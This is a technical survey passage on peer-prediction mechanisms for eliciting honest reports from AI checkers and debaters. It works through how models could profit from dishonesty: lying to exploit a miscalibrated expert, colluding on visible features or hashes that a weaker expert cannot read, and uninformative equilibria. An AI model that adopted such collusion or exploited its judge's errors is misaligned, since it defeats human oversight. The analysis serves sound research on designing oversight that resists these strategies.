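| Mechanism | What participants report | Participants | Questions | Guarantee for truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | An answer | 2 | 1 | Equilibrium, if the designer knows the common prior |
| Bayesian Truth Serum (Prelec) | An answer and a forecast of others' answers | Infinitely many in the theorem | 1 | Equilibrium under a common prior that the designer need not know |
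| Small-group version (Witkowski and Parkes) | An answer and a forecast of others' answers | At least 3 | 1, with yes-or-no answers | Equilibrium under a common prior that the designer need not know |
| Source, target and expert (Schoenebeck and Yu; Qiu and colleagues) | An answer from source and target; two forecasts from the expert | At least 3, including the expert | 1 | Equilibrium under a common prior, and no other equilibrium pays more |
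| Determinant score (Kong) | Answers only | At least 2 | At least 2C alike questions with C answers each (4 if yes-or-no) | Best whatever the others do, if strategies are constant across questions; relabelling pays the same |

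## Theorems: what participants must believe in common

Four of the five mechanisms compared above assume a common prior. The determinant score is the exception.

### Where the proofs use it

Take a source that has found s and is considering whether to report s′ instead. The expert's opening forecast comes before the report, so it plays no part in the choice. What the source expects to gain by telling the truth is

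Σₜ P(t | s) log₂ [Q(t | s) / Q(t | s′)].

P is the source's own belief about the target's report t, and Q is the expert's forecast of it. The sum can be rewritten as

D(Pₛ, Qₛ′) − D(Pₛ, Qₛ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits that someone with belief P expects to lose by submitting the forecast Q instead of P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The source therefore does better by telling the truth if the truth brings the expert closer to what the source believes than the lie would.

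In their proof of Theorem 1, Qiu and colleagues set Q equal to P. The term D(Pₛ, Qₛ) is then zero and the other term can't be negative, so no lie increases the expected reward. They also set Q equal to P to show that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, because the expected reward equals the mutual information only if P and Q agree. For P and Q to agree, the source must be able to work out how its finding changes the odds of the target's report, and the expert must arrive at the same odds when it reads the source's answer.

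The other mechanisms need this agreement too, but from someone else. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, the designer must share the participant's odds. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, the rest of the group must share them, and the group's forecasts determine how common an answer must be to count as surprisingly common.

### An expert with the wrong base rate

Return to the two checkers who are each right 80% of the time. The source believes that half of all proofs are sound. It finds this one sound and so expects the target to report "yes" with probability 0.68. The expert agrees about everyone's accuracy but has a different idea of how many proofs are sound:

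| Share of proofs the expert thinks are sound | Its forecast of "yes" at first | After "yes" | After "no" | Source expects for a truthful "yes" | Source expects for a false "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 32% | 0.096 bits | −0.296 bits |
| 80% | 68% | 76% | 50% | −0.027 | −0.096 |
| 90% | 74% | 78% | 62% | −0.029 | 0.000 |
| 95% | 77% | 79% | 70% | −0.019 | 0.030 |

At 80% the truthful source expects to lose money, although it would lose more by lying. Above about 87%, lying is the better choice. An expert that starts at 74% moves to 78% after a truthful "yes", further from the 68% the source believes, while a false "no" moves it closer, to 62%. In effect the source lies to correct the expert's optimism. It would also say "no" if it had found a flaw, so its best strategy is to say "no" every time, which gives the expert no information about the proof. That strategy earns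 the source 0.149 bits on average, compared with 0.135 for telling the truth.

A source that didn't know about the expert's optimism would have no reason to lie. Training can produce lying anyway, because it responds to the rewards a model actually receives. If half the proofs are sound but the expert forecasts as though 90% were, a model that drifts towards answering "no" will get more reward. For a trained model, then, P is best read as the actual frequencies of the target's answers, and the common prior assumption requires the expert to forecast them well.

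Qiu and colleagues take a step in this direction by showing the expert three earlier questions with the participants' answers before each forecast, so that it can learn how the target tends to respond. Training the expert on its reward could also improve its forecasts, but they didn't use that reward in their experiments.

### Conditions that are easily confused with it

Even with a common prior, each possible finding must lead a participant to different beliefs about the others' findings, as Zhang and Chen (2014) prove in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*. This condition is known as stochastic relevance. Suppose a checker can find either an algebra error or a missing case, and would have the same beliefs about its peers' findings after either one. Under any payment rule, a given report then has the same expected payment after either finding, so the checker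 loses nothing by swapping the two in its reports. This is true even if the designer knows the whole prior.

Zhang and Chen require only that a participant's finding be informative about the other participants taken together. For example, a participant might learn whether two others disagree, but not what either of them found. This doesn't help it predict either one alone, so a mechanism that pairs it with one participant at a time gives it no reward, even though its information may be useful.

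According to Zhang and Chen, the mechanisms of Miller and colleagues, Prelec, and Witkowski and Parkes also assume that, given the truth, participants draw their findings independently from the same distribution. Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues allows any joint distribution, so truthful reporting can be an equilibrium even among checkers that share their mistakes. But shared mistakes can also raise the payment. If two checkers with 80% accuracy always fail on the same proofs, rather than independently, the source's expected payment rises from 0.096 bits to 1 bit, even though the source is right no more often.

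Finally, participants must update by Bayes' rule. Even if the source in the table had shared the expert's prior that 90% of proofs are sound, it could still have arrived at 68% by ignoring that base rate once it had its own finding. It would then see the same advantage in lying.

### Doing without a common prior

Miller and colleagues suggested that a designer could estimate the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that this works only if people were already rating honestly, which would make peer prediction unnecessary. They also think it unreasonable to expect every participant to start from the same beliefs.

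Their alternative asks each checker to forecast whether another checker will find the proof sound, once before seeing the proof and once after. If the forecast rises, the mechanism records the checker's finding as "yes", and if it falls, "no". A proper scoring rule rewards both forecasts against the finding recorded for another checker. Suppose one checker believes that half of proofs are sound and another believes that 90% are. When both find a proof sound, the first checker's forecast rises from 50% to 68% and the second's from 74% to 78%, so the mechanism records "yes" for both. A checker needs to know only that its peer's forecast moves in the direction of the peer's finding, not where that forecast started. It also can't gain by faking the direction of its own forecast, which affects only what other checkers receive.

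The forecast made before checking is essential because the second forecast alone doesn't show what a checker found. A checker who starts with even odds that a proof is sound, and then finds a flaw, puts the chance that a peer will say "yes" at 32%. A pessimist who thinks only one proof in 17 is sound, but finds this one sound, also arrives at 32%.

This design works only for yes-or-no findings, and it still assumes that signals are independent given the truth. The designer must also get a forecast from the participant before it has its signal. Witkowski and Parkes give the example of a reviewer who sees a paper's title and abstract first and the full text later. A designer can withhold a proof from a language model in the same way. But if the model would answer from what it already knows, it may get its signal just by reading the question, leaving the designer no chance to ask for a forecast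 first.

A second version replaces the later forecast with a "yes" or "no". In its simplest form, it applies a quadratic score to (1 − 2d)y + 2dx, where y is the first forecast, x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and d is a fixed step. The designer must now know enough about everyone's beliefs to choose a d no larger than the gap between each participant's forecasts after "yes" and after "no". That gap is 36 percentage points for the checker with even odds and 17 for the optimist. If d is too large, a participant can do better by giving the same answer whatever it finds.

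Faltings and colleagues relax a different part of the assumption with the Peer Truth Serum. Participants begin with the same prior, but they may react to their findings in different ways as long as each reaction is self-predicting. This means that finding o raises the probability of a peer's o by a larger factor than that of any other answer x:

P(o | o) / P(o) > P(x | o) / P(x).

The mechanism publishes R, the share of earlier reports that gave each answer. A participant receives 1/R(r) if its report r matches a peer's, and nothing otherwise. After finding o, it expects to receive P(x | o)/R(x) for reporting x. If R equals the prior, this is the factor in the condition, so reporting truthfully has the highest expected reward however strongly the participant reacts to o.

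R doesn't have to be exact. In the example with even odds, honesty remains the best reply as long as the published share of "yes" is between 32% and 68%. Outside that range, participants lie in favor of whichever answer they think is under-reported. Faltings and colleagues call such lies helpful because they move the published shares towards the true ones, provided the participants' prior is better than R. In that case they guarantee an accurate tally in the long run, given a stream of new participants who don't communicate and who each report once on the same thing. Until then, the participants may all settle on one under-reported answer without looking at the question, so the guarantee is of little use to a designer who wants to reward individual answers correctly.

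The participants' priors also cannot differ freely. With two possible answers, they may differ if each is more accurate than the published shares. With three or more, Faltings and colleagues prove that no mechanism that asks only for answers can guarantee even an accurate tally. The difficulty is that the pessimist above holds the same belief about its peer as the checker that found a flaw. If payment depends only on answers, the same report pays best for both, and one of them has to lie to give it.

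Rewarding simple agreement works without a common prior if every participant thinks its peer's most likely finding is the same as its own. The best-informed participants are the least likely to think this. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but expects others to see only a lynx, and who therefore does better to answer "lynx". An AI system that knows more than its peers has the same incentive to give the less informed answer it expects from them.

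### A large crowd with different priors

Qiu and colleagues describe the shared prior as the biggest barrier to using their method, and their Theorem 2 tries to replace it with numbers. The n participants and m experts may all have different priors, but each prior is an independent draw from one population of priors. Two constants limit how varied the population can be:

- I₀ limits how strongly answers are related within any one prior. For every pair of answers from two participants, it bounds the absolute value of log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].
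- L₀ limits disagreement between priors. For any answer a participant might give, it bounds the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two priors assign to it.

Let |A| be the number of possible answers, ε a tolerance and δ a probability of failure. The theorem requires both m and n to be at least

[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log [(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Then, with probability 1 − δ, truthful reporting by all participants and experts is an ε-equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain more than ε by departing from it. The theorem covers a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Intuitively, a lie designed around one expert's peculiar beliefs will not work on a large crowd.

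With I₀ = L₀ = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 320. With four possible answers, the logarithm is log 100 = 4.6, so the requirement is about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Qiu and colleagues also mention allowing any text of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters as an answer. There are about 10²¹⁵⁶ such texts, which raises the logarithm to nearly 5,000 and the requirement to about 1.6 million of each.

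A value of 1 for both constants is also generous. L₀ = 1 means that any two priors' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most a factor of 2.7, and two language models can easily differ by more over a long text. To show that the bounds are realistic, Qiu and colleagues suggest that everyone might give each of four options at least a 1% chance. If that floor also applies after reading another participant's answer, I₀ and L₀ can each be as large as 4.6, and the requirement becomes about 7,500. Free text can't have such a floor, because at most 100 answers can each have a probability of 1%.

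In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four participants, all copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, and one expert. They call the results consistent with Theorem 2. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a small pool may work well. But the guarantee doesn't cover a pool of five, and copies of one model aren't independent draws from a varied population.

With natural logarithms, the tolerance of 0.1 is about 0.14 bits. In the example with even odds, the source loses an average of 0.39 bits per lie, so a source that reversed a random third of its findings would lose about 0.13 bits per question and still be within the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 takes about 18,000 participants for four answers. The formula for the number of participants may also be wrong, because the proof refers to a term with ε² where the theorem has ε. If ε² is right,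 even a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 18,000 participants.

Adding more experts doesn't remove the incentive to lie for a participant whose prior is unusual. The proof first assumes that the participant's prior is the geometric average of the population's priors, then averages over participants, so its guarantee is for a typical participant. Suppose nine in ten experts think that 90% of proofs are sound and the rest think that half are. If the experts' probabilities are averaged, a source who thinks that half of proofs are sound, and finds that this one is, still gains about 0.006 bits by saying "no", however many experts there are. The gain is small, but it goes to a participant who disagrees with most of the experts and who, on a hard question, may know better than they do.

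### Should rational agents share a prior?

Economists have argued for decades over whether the common prior is a requirement of rationality or a convenience. John Harsanyi built it into the theory of games with incomplete information in the late 1960s. In his model, each player receives private information drawn from a single distribution that all the players know, so any difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in information. Robert Aumann later defended this view, arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. His 1976 agreement theorem shows that if two people share a prior, and each one's probability for some event is common knowledge between them (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), then the two probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence.

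Stephen Morris replied in 1995 that Bayesian rationality governs how people revise their beliefs but not which beliefs they start with. Faruk Gul added in 1998 that there is usually no earlier moment at which the players held the prior. They have beliefs now, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a device for describing these. Requiring them all to fit a single distribution therefore needs a separate justification. Aumann defended his position in a reply to Gul the same year.

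Two copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they assign the same probabilities to everything until they receive different inputs. This is probably as close as real agents will come to the common prior that Harsanyi described. Models from different developers have learned from overlapping data, and by Aumann's argument their beliefs should be similar where the data are the same. But architecture, training method and random initialisation also influence what a model concludes from its data, much like the different starting points Morris had in mind. When two debaters have more in common, it is more plausible that they share a prior but less plausible that their mistakes are independent.

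The assumption of a common prior is more doubtful for the expert than for the debaters, since the expert may be a much smaller model. Qiu and colleagues treat a gap in capability as private information held by the stronger model. On Harsanyi's view this is legitimate, and the expert is merely uninformed. But an uninformed expert with the right prior would still know how each possible answer bears on the others. A small model that has never understood a subject may instead have the wrong probabilities, like the expert with the wrong base rate.

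The same goes for a person who acts as the expert for an AI system. The system has learned from a large amount of human writing and may predict the person's expectations well, while the person knows little about how the system's answers depend on what it knows. If the system can tell that the person is too optimistic, it is in the same position as the source that always says "no". A debater that knows its judge's errors can exploit them in much the same way. Peer prediction with a human expert therefore removes the need to trust a verdict on the question, but it requires trust in the person's forecasts of what AI systems will say.

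### Reporting after a debate

Debate participants hear arguments before they settle on an answer, which undermines the independence that many of the proofs assume. If two checkers read the same transcript and a misleading speech persuades one of them, it will probably persuade the other, so their errors are not independent given the truth.

For example, suppose the transcript favors the right answer on 80% of proofs. Each checker goes along with it half the time, at random, and otherwise relies on its own examination, which is also right 80% of the time. The checkers are still 80% accurate, but they now agree on 76% of proofs, up from 68%, and the source's expected payment more than doubles, from 0.096 to 0.205 bits. A source that skips the proof and always repeats the transcript's conclusion expects even more, 0.366 bits. (These figures assume an expert that understands each strategy but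 hasn't read the transcript.)

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse this problem in peer grading, where students can coordinate their grades using an essay's length or formatting without reading it. They prove that when participants share a signal that takes little effort to observe, no mechanism that works without knowing how the signals are distributed can guarantee that the truthful equilibrium gives the highest reward. Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues doesn't cover this situation because it gives each participant a single personal answer to report or distort, while a checker with both a transcript and its own finding has two.

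The designer could let the expert read the transcript before its opening forecast. Repeating the transcript would then earn nothing, because the expert would learn nothing from it. But the payment for an honest report in the example would also fall, to about 0.0075 bits, less than a tenth of its value without a debate. Aumann's theorem implies that if honest participants with a common prior exchange arguments until their probabilities are common knowledge, they end up with the same probability. An expert that has followed the exchange can then predict each report of that probability, so it has no reason to pay for it.

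Participants could instead report before the debate begins. Their findings would then be as independent as their training allows, but they wouldn't have heard the arguments, and debate is meant for questions that checkers can't settle alone. The incentive also shrinks quickly as questions get harder. With even odds, independent errors and an equally accurate target, a truthful source's expected reward is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its margin over chance. It is 0.096 bits at 80% accuracy, 0.0012 at 60% and 0.00007 at 55%. Reports made beforehand also give the debaters no reward for arguing well, so the speeches would need a separate reward.

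## Theorems: equilibria that pay as well as the truth, or better

Incentive compatibility makes truth-telling an equilibrium but doesn't ensure that participants play it. The mechanisms above also have other equilibria, and in some of them participants' payoffs are at least as high as under honesty, while the designer learns nothing about the question.

Any mechanism that compares reports only with each other has at least one uninformative equilibrium. If participants had to choose from a fixed list of reports without looking at the question, the game would have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, though it might involve random choices. The same choices remain an equilibrium when participants can look, because if nobody else's report depends on the question, what a participant finds doesn't affect what its own report will earn, and it has no reason to change its choice.

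### Swapped answers

In the example with even odds and 80% accuracy, suppose both checkers say "no" when they find a proof sound and "yes" when they find a flaw. Each pair of reports is then as common as if they were honest. Any formula that calculates payments from the reports therefore gives the same average payment in both cases, so if honesty is an equilibrium here, swapping the answers is one too.

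When 90% of proofs are sound, honest checkers say "yes" 74% of the time and swapping checkers only 26%, a difference that a designer who knows the prior can use. Miller and colleagues' rule then gives an average score of −0.81 bits for honesty and −1.30 for joint swapping. Under mutual information and the determinant, swapping still scores the same as honesty.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that one extra bit of information, which answer should be more common, may be enough to tell swapping from honesty. A few known answers would also be enough. Given eleven proofs whose soundness the designer knows, an honest checker has a 99% chance of being right on most of them, and a swapping checker has a 1% chance. But this catches only a checker that swaps on every proof. Participants that can tell which proofs the designer can check could be honest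 about those and swap on the rest.

### Agreement without looking

Under Miller and colleagues' rule, honest checkers in the even-odds example score −0.90 bits on average. Two checkers that always say "yes" match every time and score −0.56 on every proof. Neither can improve its score by switching to "no", which would score −1.64.

Under the source, target and expert design, what the source earns when all participants always say "yes" depends on what the expert believes. If the expert knows they always say "yes", it forecasts "yes" with certainty before reading the source's report, and the source earns zero. If the expert instead treats every report as honest, the source's report raises its forecast of "yes" from 50% to 68%, and the target always says "yes". The source then earns 0.444 bits, more than four times the 0.096 bits it would earn by reporting honestly.

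Qiu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 relies on the first kind of expert. It assumes that, at any equilibrium, the expert interprets each report in light of the strategy that produced it. A language model with fixed weights can do this only through its prompt. Their own expert has earlier answers in its prompt, so it probably falls somewhere between the two kinds. In one of their tests, a deceptive majority did outscore the honest participants.

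Experts can get a higher reward in another equilibrium than in the truthful one, contrary to Theorem 1, whose proof covers only the participants. An expert's reward averages −1.90 bits when the participants are honest, but the expert can forecast perfectly and score 0 when they always say "yes". Training the expert on this reward would therefore teach it to recognise collusion, as the guarantee requires, but not to favour honest participants.

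### A feature that everyone can see

Suppose the participants can all see an irrelevant feature of each proof that is equally likely to take either of two values, such as whether its word count is odd or even. They answer "yes" for even and "no" for odd. An expert that can't see the feature, but has learned that their reports always match, goes from 50% to 100% confidence in another participant's report when it reads the source's report. The source earns 1 bit on every question.

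No yes-or-no report can earn more than that on average, because the target's report contains at most 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. Honest checkers could equal it only by agreeing on every proof. With 90% accuracy they agree on 82% of proofs and earn 0.32 bits. The following table compares the average payments for two participants with 80% accuracy and even odds:

| What both participants do | Miller and colleagues | Source, target and expert, if the expert adapts | Source, target and expert, if the expert assumes honesty | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Determinant, per four questions |
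|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | −0.90 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Swap every answer | −0.90 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Always say "yes" | −0.56 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the feature | −0.56 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The multi-question rules give no reward for constant answers, but they give a high reward for reporting a feature that varies from one question to the next. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, reporting a feature that everyone can see clearly earns an information score of zero, because everyone forecasts the answers correctly and no answer is more common than the group predicted. But if each participant reads the feature correctly only 90% of the time, reporting it earns an average information score of 0.21 in a large group, compared with 0.18 for an honest opinion of the proof.

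This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, in which a participant can only report or transform its opinion of the proof. The number of words isn't a transformation of that opinion, so the model excludes this strategy.

A designer could extend the model by treating the opinion and the feature as one signal. Reporting both would then be "truthful" and would earn 1.096 bits, 1 bit of which would come from the word count. A participant limited to "yes" or "no" can't report both, and it earns more by reporting the feature than the opinion. A participant that writes free text could report both, so the reward would encourage it to fill its answers with irrelevant details that it expects its peers to mention.

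As with a debate transcript, the reward disappears if the expert can also see the feature and understands the convention. The features that matter most are therefore ones that the participants can work out but a weaker expert can't. Gao and colleagues mention hashing, which turns a description into a scrambled number. The expert could award the full bit without understanding the hash, because a run of earlier questions with matching answers would be enough to teach it that the two participants agree.

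The impossibility theorem of Gao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, generalises this example. The proof supposes that a mechanism can elicit two kinds of signal, and that honest reports of the first pay at least as much as honest reports of the second. If the designer wants the second signal but participants can see both, they earn at least as much by all reporting the first. The mechanism can't correct for this because it has no information about which signal the designer wants. If the second signal also takes effort to obtain and the first is free, every participant strictly prefers the equilibrium in which they all report the first.

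The reward for a careful opinion can also be small in practice. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes (2016) simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. The gain from effort was relatively low under all of them because the graders often disagreed.

### When the designer can check some answers

A designer who can sometimes obtain a trusted evaluation can use it to make honesty more attractive. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of doing so. In both, the designer checks each report with probability p and pays the participant for agreeing with the trusted evaluation. For unchecked reports, one uses a peer-prediction mechanism to set the payment and the other pays a flat fee.

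They prove that a designer using peer prediction needs at least as many checks to guarantee that the truthful equilibrium pays the most as a designer using a flat fee needs to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. The proof covers every mechanism they knew of that works without knowledge of the prior. The result is surprising because peer prediction draws on more information, which seems like it should reduce the number of checks.

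Suppose that examining a proof takes effort worth 0.03 to a checker, that the trusted evaluation is always right, and that the designer pays for agreement with it by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement on a different question. When its report is checked, an honest checker with 80% accuracy expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and one that reports the word count expects 0. If the designer checks a fraction p of reports and pays a flat fee for the rest, examining the proof is worthwhile when 0.3p is more than 0.03, so the designer has to check just over 10% of reports.

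If the designer applies the same rule between peers to the unchecked reports, honest checkers earn 0.18 on each and checkers that report the word count earn 0.5. For honesty to pay more, p has to satisfy

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − p),

which means checking more than 56% of reports. Peer prediction makes things worse because the checks first have to outweigh what the group earns by coordinating. With a flat fee, a participant's pay doesn't depend on the others at all.

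The trusted evaluations can contain errors. If they are right only 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the checkers', an honest checker's gain from a check falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and the flat-fee design requires checking half of all reports. If the work takes the participant no effort, any positive rate of checking is enough in principle, although a low rate gives a weak incentive.

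The theorem is about guaranteeing honesty. A designer who only needs honesty to be one equilibrium among several can often achieve that without checking any reports. The theorem also requires that participants can't tell in advance which reports the designer will check, and that the designer can check questions of the same kind as the unchecked ones.

Gao and colleagues also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that makes peer prediction more useful by arranging students in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and the mechanism scores each lower layer against the one above. If the checks are strong enough to keep the top layer honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down the tree, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But every student has to know which layer they are in.

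### Two debaters with opposed rewards

The rewards in the 2018 debate game are zero-sum, so the debaters cannot both gain from a lie. But with only two debaters, no zero-sum score based only on their reports can give them a strict incentive to be honest.

Let U(x, y) be the first debater's expected payment when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. The opponent receives −U(x, y). Write T for telling the truth and F for swapping every answer. If the mechanism has to work for every prior, honesty must be an equilibrium under the actual prior and also under the one in which the two answers have exchanged roles. Honest debaters under the exchanged prior produce the same reports as swapping debaters under the actual one, so swapping by both must be an equilibrium as well. It follows that

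U(T, T) ≥ U(F, T) ≥ U(F, F) ≥ U(T, F) ≥ U(T, T).

The first debater can't gain by leaving either equilibrium, which gives the first and third inequalities. The same is true of the opponent, which gives the other two. Since the chain begins and ends with the same quantity, all of these payments are equal. In particular, U(F, T) = U(T, T), so a debater that lies on every question against an honest opponent earns the same as an honest debater would. This is an instance of a standard result that equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that each player can take its strategy from a different equilibrium without changing what either receives.

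Knowing the prior doesn't help the designer. Suppose one debater ignores the question and guesses, giving each answer as often as it would when honest. Its reports are then unrelated to its opponent's, and the pairs of reports have the same frequencies whichever debater is guessing, so the first debater's expected payment is V in both cases. For honesty to be an equilibrium, the first debater must not gain by guessing, so U(T, T) ≥ V. Its opponent must not gain by guessing either, so U(T, T) ≤ V. Guessing therefore pays exactly as much as honesty. No single guess can pay more than the truth, and the guesses pay the same as the truth on average, so each answer must earn the same whatever the debater has found.

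For example, suppose each debater receives its own score as a source minus its opponent's. With an expert that knows the true probabilities, both scores equal log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] for reports a and b, so the difference is zero whatever the debaters say.

Adding a separate checker who reports on the same proof changes this. Each debater's reward is its score for predicting the checker's report minus its opponent's score. The debaters' rewards still sum to zero, but each debater can affect only its own score. If the checker is honest, a debater expects 0.096 bits for telling the truth and −0.296 bits for lying. The checker needs its own incentive to be honest, and all three could still swap their answers together.

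The designer could instead replace the zero-sum reward with one that both debaters receive when one's report helps predict the other's. Honesty then becomes strictly better against an honest opponent, but both debaters again benefit from agreeing, which brings back all the equilibria in the table above.

A judge barely better than chance can also break the tie. Suppose the judge is right 51% of the time, and a debater earns 1 if only its own answer matches the verdict, −1 if only its opponent's does, and 0 otherwise. A debater that finds a proof sound expects the judge to agree with probability 50.6%, so honesty earns it 0.012 more on average than lying, whatever the opponent says. This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the debaters' findings and that the debaters can't influence the verdict.

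### Making the truth pay best

A common response to unwanted equilibria is to make them pay less than the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) did this for equilibria in which participants always give the same answer, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) showed when the guarantee extends to more than two possible answers. Schoenebeck and Yu prove a similar result for three participants answering one question. Under their mechanisms, truth is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a participant who deviates while the others stay truthful earns less. It also pays strictly more than every other equilibrium except relabellings, which pay the same.

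Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, go further by assuming that the designer knows the prior. They classify all the equilibria of Miller and colleagues' mechanism with yes-or-no signals. With a carefully chosen proper scoring rule, truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. A small change to the mechanism makes truth-telling pay more than the uninformative equilibria too. Their analysis often assumes that one answer is more common than the other, because when both are equally likely, honest reporting can't be distinguished from everyone swapping the two answers.

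One such change is to penalise each participant when the others agree. Suppose three checkers are scored under Miller and colleagues' rule with even odds, and each loses 2 bits whenever the other two agree. Honest checkers are penalised 68% of the time, so their average falls to −2.26. Checkers that always say "yes" are penalised every time and average −2.56. Honesty is still an equilibrium because no checker can reduce its own penalty by changing its report. The penalty works equally well against the word-count convention, because a designer who knows how often honest checkers agree can penalise agreement that is too frequent. A designer who doesn't know the prior can't set the penalty correctly.

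Some designs give the group the same total reward in every equilibrium. The Bayesian Truth Serum does this when α = 1, because the participants' information and prediction scores then always add up to zero. Neither collusion nor honesty can raise the group's total.

Giving the truthful equilibrium the highest reward is useful if participants can discuss which equilibrium to play or reason their way to the best one. A participant in training instead adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, given what the others are doing at the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, for example, two models that always say "yes" both receive zero, and neither can increase its reward by becoming honest alone.

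### Making the truth the obvious choice

Participants may also settle on honesty because they expect each other to, an outcome the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In one experiment, some participants found the uninformative equilibria on their own. Kong and colleagues note that participants in that experiment were told only about the payments, not about a truthful equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would have a reason to encourage honest answers.

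This reply is stronger against the equilibrium that swaps "yes" and "no" than against the one where everyone always says "yes". Swapping requires every participant to use the words against their ordinary meaning and to expect its peers to do the same. Language models learn the ordinary meanings from the same kinds of text, so they are unlikely to start out swapping them. Always saying "yes" is at least as simple as telling the truth, and it saves the work of checking the proof. Copies of one model may also share a habit, such as judging long proofs more favourably, that acts as an unplanned convention.

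### Where learning leads

Training that starts near honesty may not stay there. Suppose a share q of a checker's possible peers always say "yes" and the rest are honest. A checker that finds a flaw expects a random peer to say "yes" with probability 0.32(1 − q) + q. This probability reaches one half when q is 26%. Miller and colleagues' rule makes honesty the best reply only while q is below that level. Above it, a checker does better by always saying "yes", which makes honesty even less attractive to the others.

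Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest checker in the same population averages 0.18(1 − q), and one that always says "yes" averages zero. Honesty is therefore better as long as any peer is honest. If the dishonest peers report the word count instead, joining them earns 0.5q on average, which is better than honesty once q exceeds 26%, the same tipping point as before.

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes modeled this process in *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. In their model, strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. They measured a mechanism's robustness by the size of truth's basin of attraction, the range of starting mixtures of strategies from which the population becomes honest. Multi-question mechanisms such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's were more robust than mechanisms that simply pay for agreement.

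Their participants had signals that matched the possible reports. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers participants whose signal is a number, such as a degree of confidence in a proof, but who can report only "high" or "low". In its main example, each signal is the sum of a common component and an individual error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The designer asks participants to report "high" if their signal is above a threshold.

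Suppose the designer rewards simple agreement and sets the threshold at 0.1. A participant with a signal of 0.11 should say "high", but it sees only a 48% chance that its peer's signal is above 0.1, so it says "low". Others just above the threshold do the same. The effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone always says "low". If the threshold starts below zero, it drifts the other way until everyone says "high". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and even the smallest error starts the drift.

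Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule reverses the drift in this example. At a threshold of 0.1, honest participants say "high" about 47% of the time, so the 48% chance is a reason to say "high". The threshold moves back towards zero and stays there. Frongillo and colleagues find similar behaviour for the determinant score and for Witkowski and Parkes's small-group mechanism. The designer avoids the uninformative equilibria but loses control over what the answers mean, because in many cases only one threshold is stable, and it depends on how the signals are distributed. A designer who wanted "sound" to mean "almost certainly sound" might not be able to get it. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer reports, for example "low", "medium" or "high", and then combining two of the categories, which gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from.

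Feng and colleagues prove what happens when two participants learn from their rewards under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the previous round's question as the different question. In each round, each participant chooses to tell the truth, swap, always say "yes" or always say "no". Participants keep a running total of what each option would have earned and favour the one with the highest total.

The totals for the constant options stay between −1 and 1, because saying "yes" earns 1 when the peer changes from "no" to "yes" and loses 1 when it changes back. The totals for truth and swapping are always equal and opposite. If one learner favours truth and the other favours swapping, both lose by it and drift back towards favouring neither. Eventually, by chance, they both favour the same option. From then on, each learner's behaviour adds to the other's total for that option, and with probability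 1 they end up either both honest or both swapping.

In the even-odds example, exchanging truth and swapping leaves the process unchanged, so learners with no initial preference end up swapping half the time. A large enough initial lead for truth makes swapping as unlikely as the designer wants. This result is the best theoretical support for starting training near honesty, but it covers only two learners and yes-or-no signals that are positively related.

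Learners can meet a common standard for good learning, called no regret, without being truthful. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does on average at least as well as it would have done by sticking to any single option. Feng and colleagues show that, for every mechanism that bases each payment on a fixed number of recent rounds, two learners can have no regret while following a sequence of answers that ignores their signals.

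The convergence theorem also had to be corrected. The version published in 2022 omitted the condition that a learner's chance of trying a trailing option must shrink fast enough as the leading option pulls ahead. Without this condition, the probability that the learners choose the shared option still approaches 1, but they might never stop occasionally choosing other options. The simulations published with the theorem don't confirm it, because their code generated signals that violated the theorem's assumption about how the signals are related.

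None of the four options uses a visible feature of the question. If the learners could also report the word count, two that both leaned towards doing so would each add 0.5 per round to that option's total, compared with 0.18 for two honest learners. The feedback that sustains honesty would then also sustain reporting the word count.

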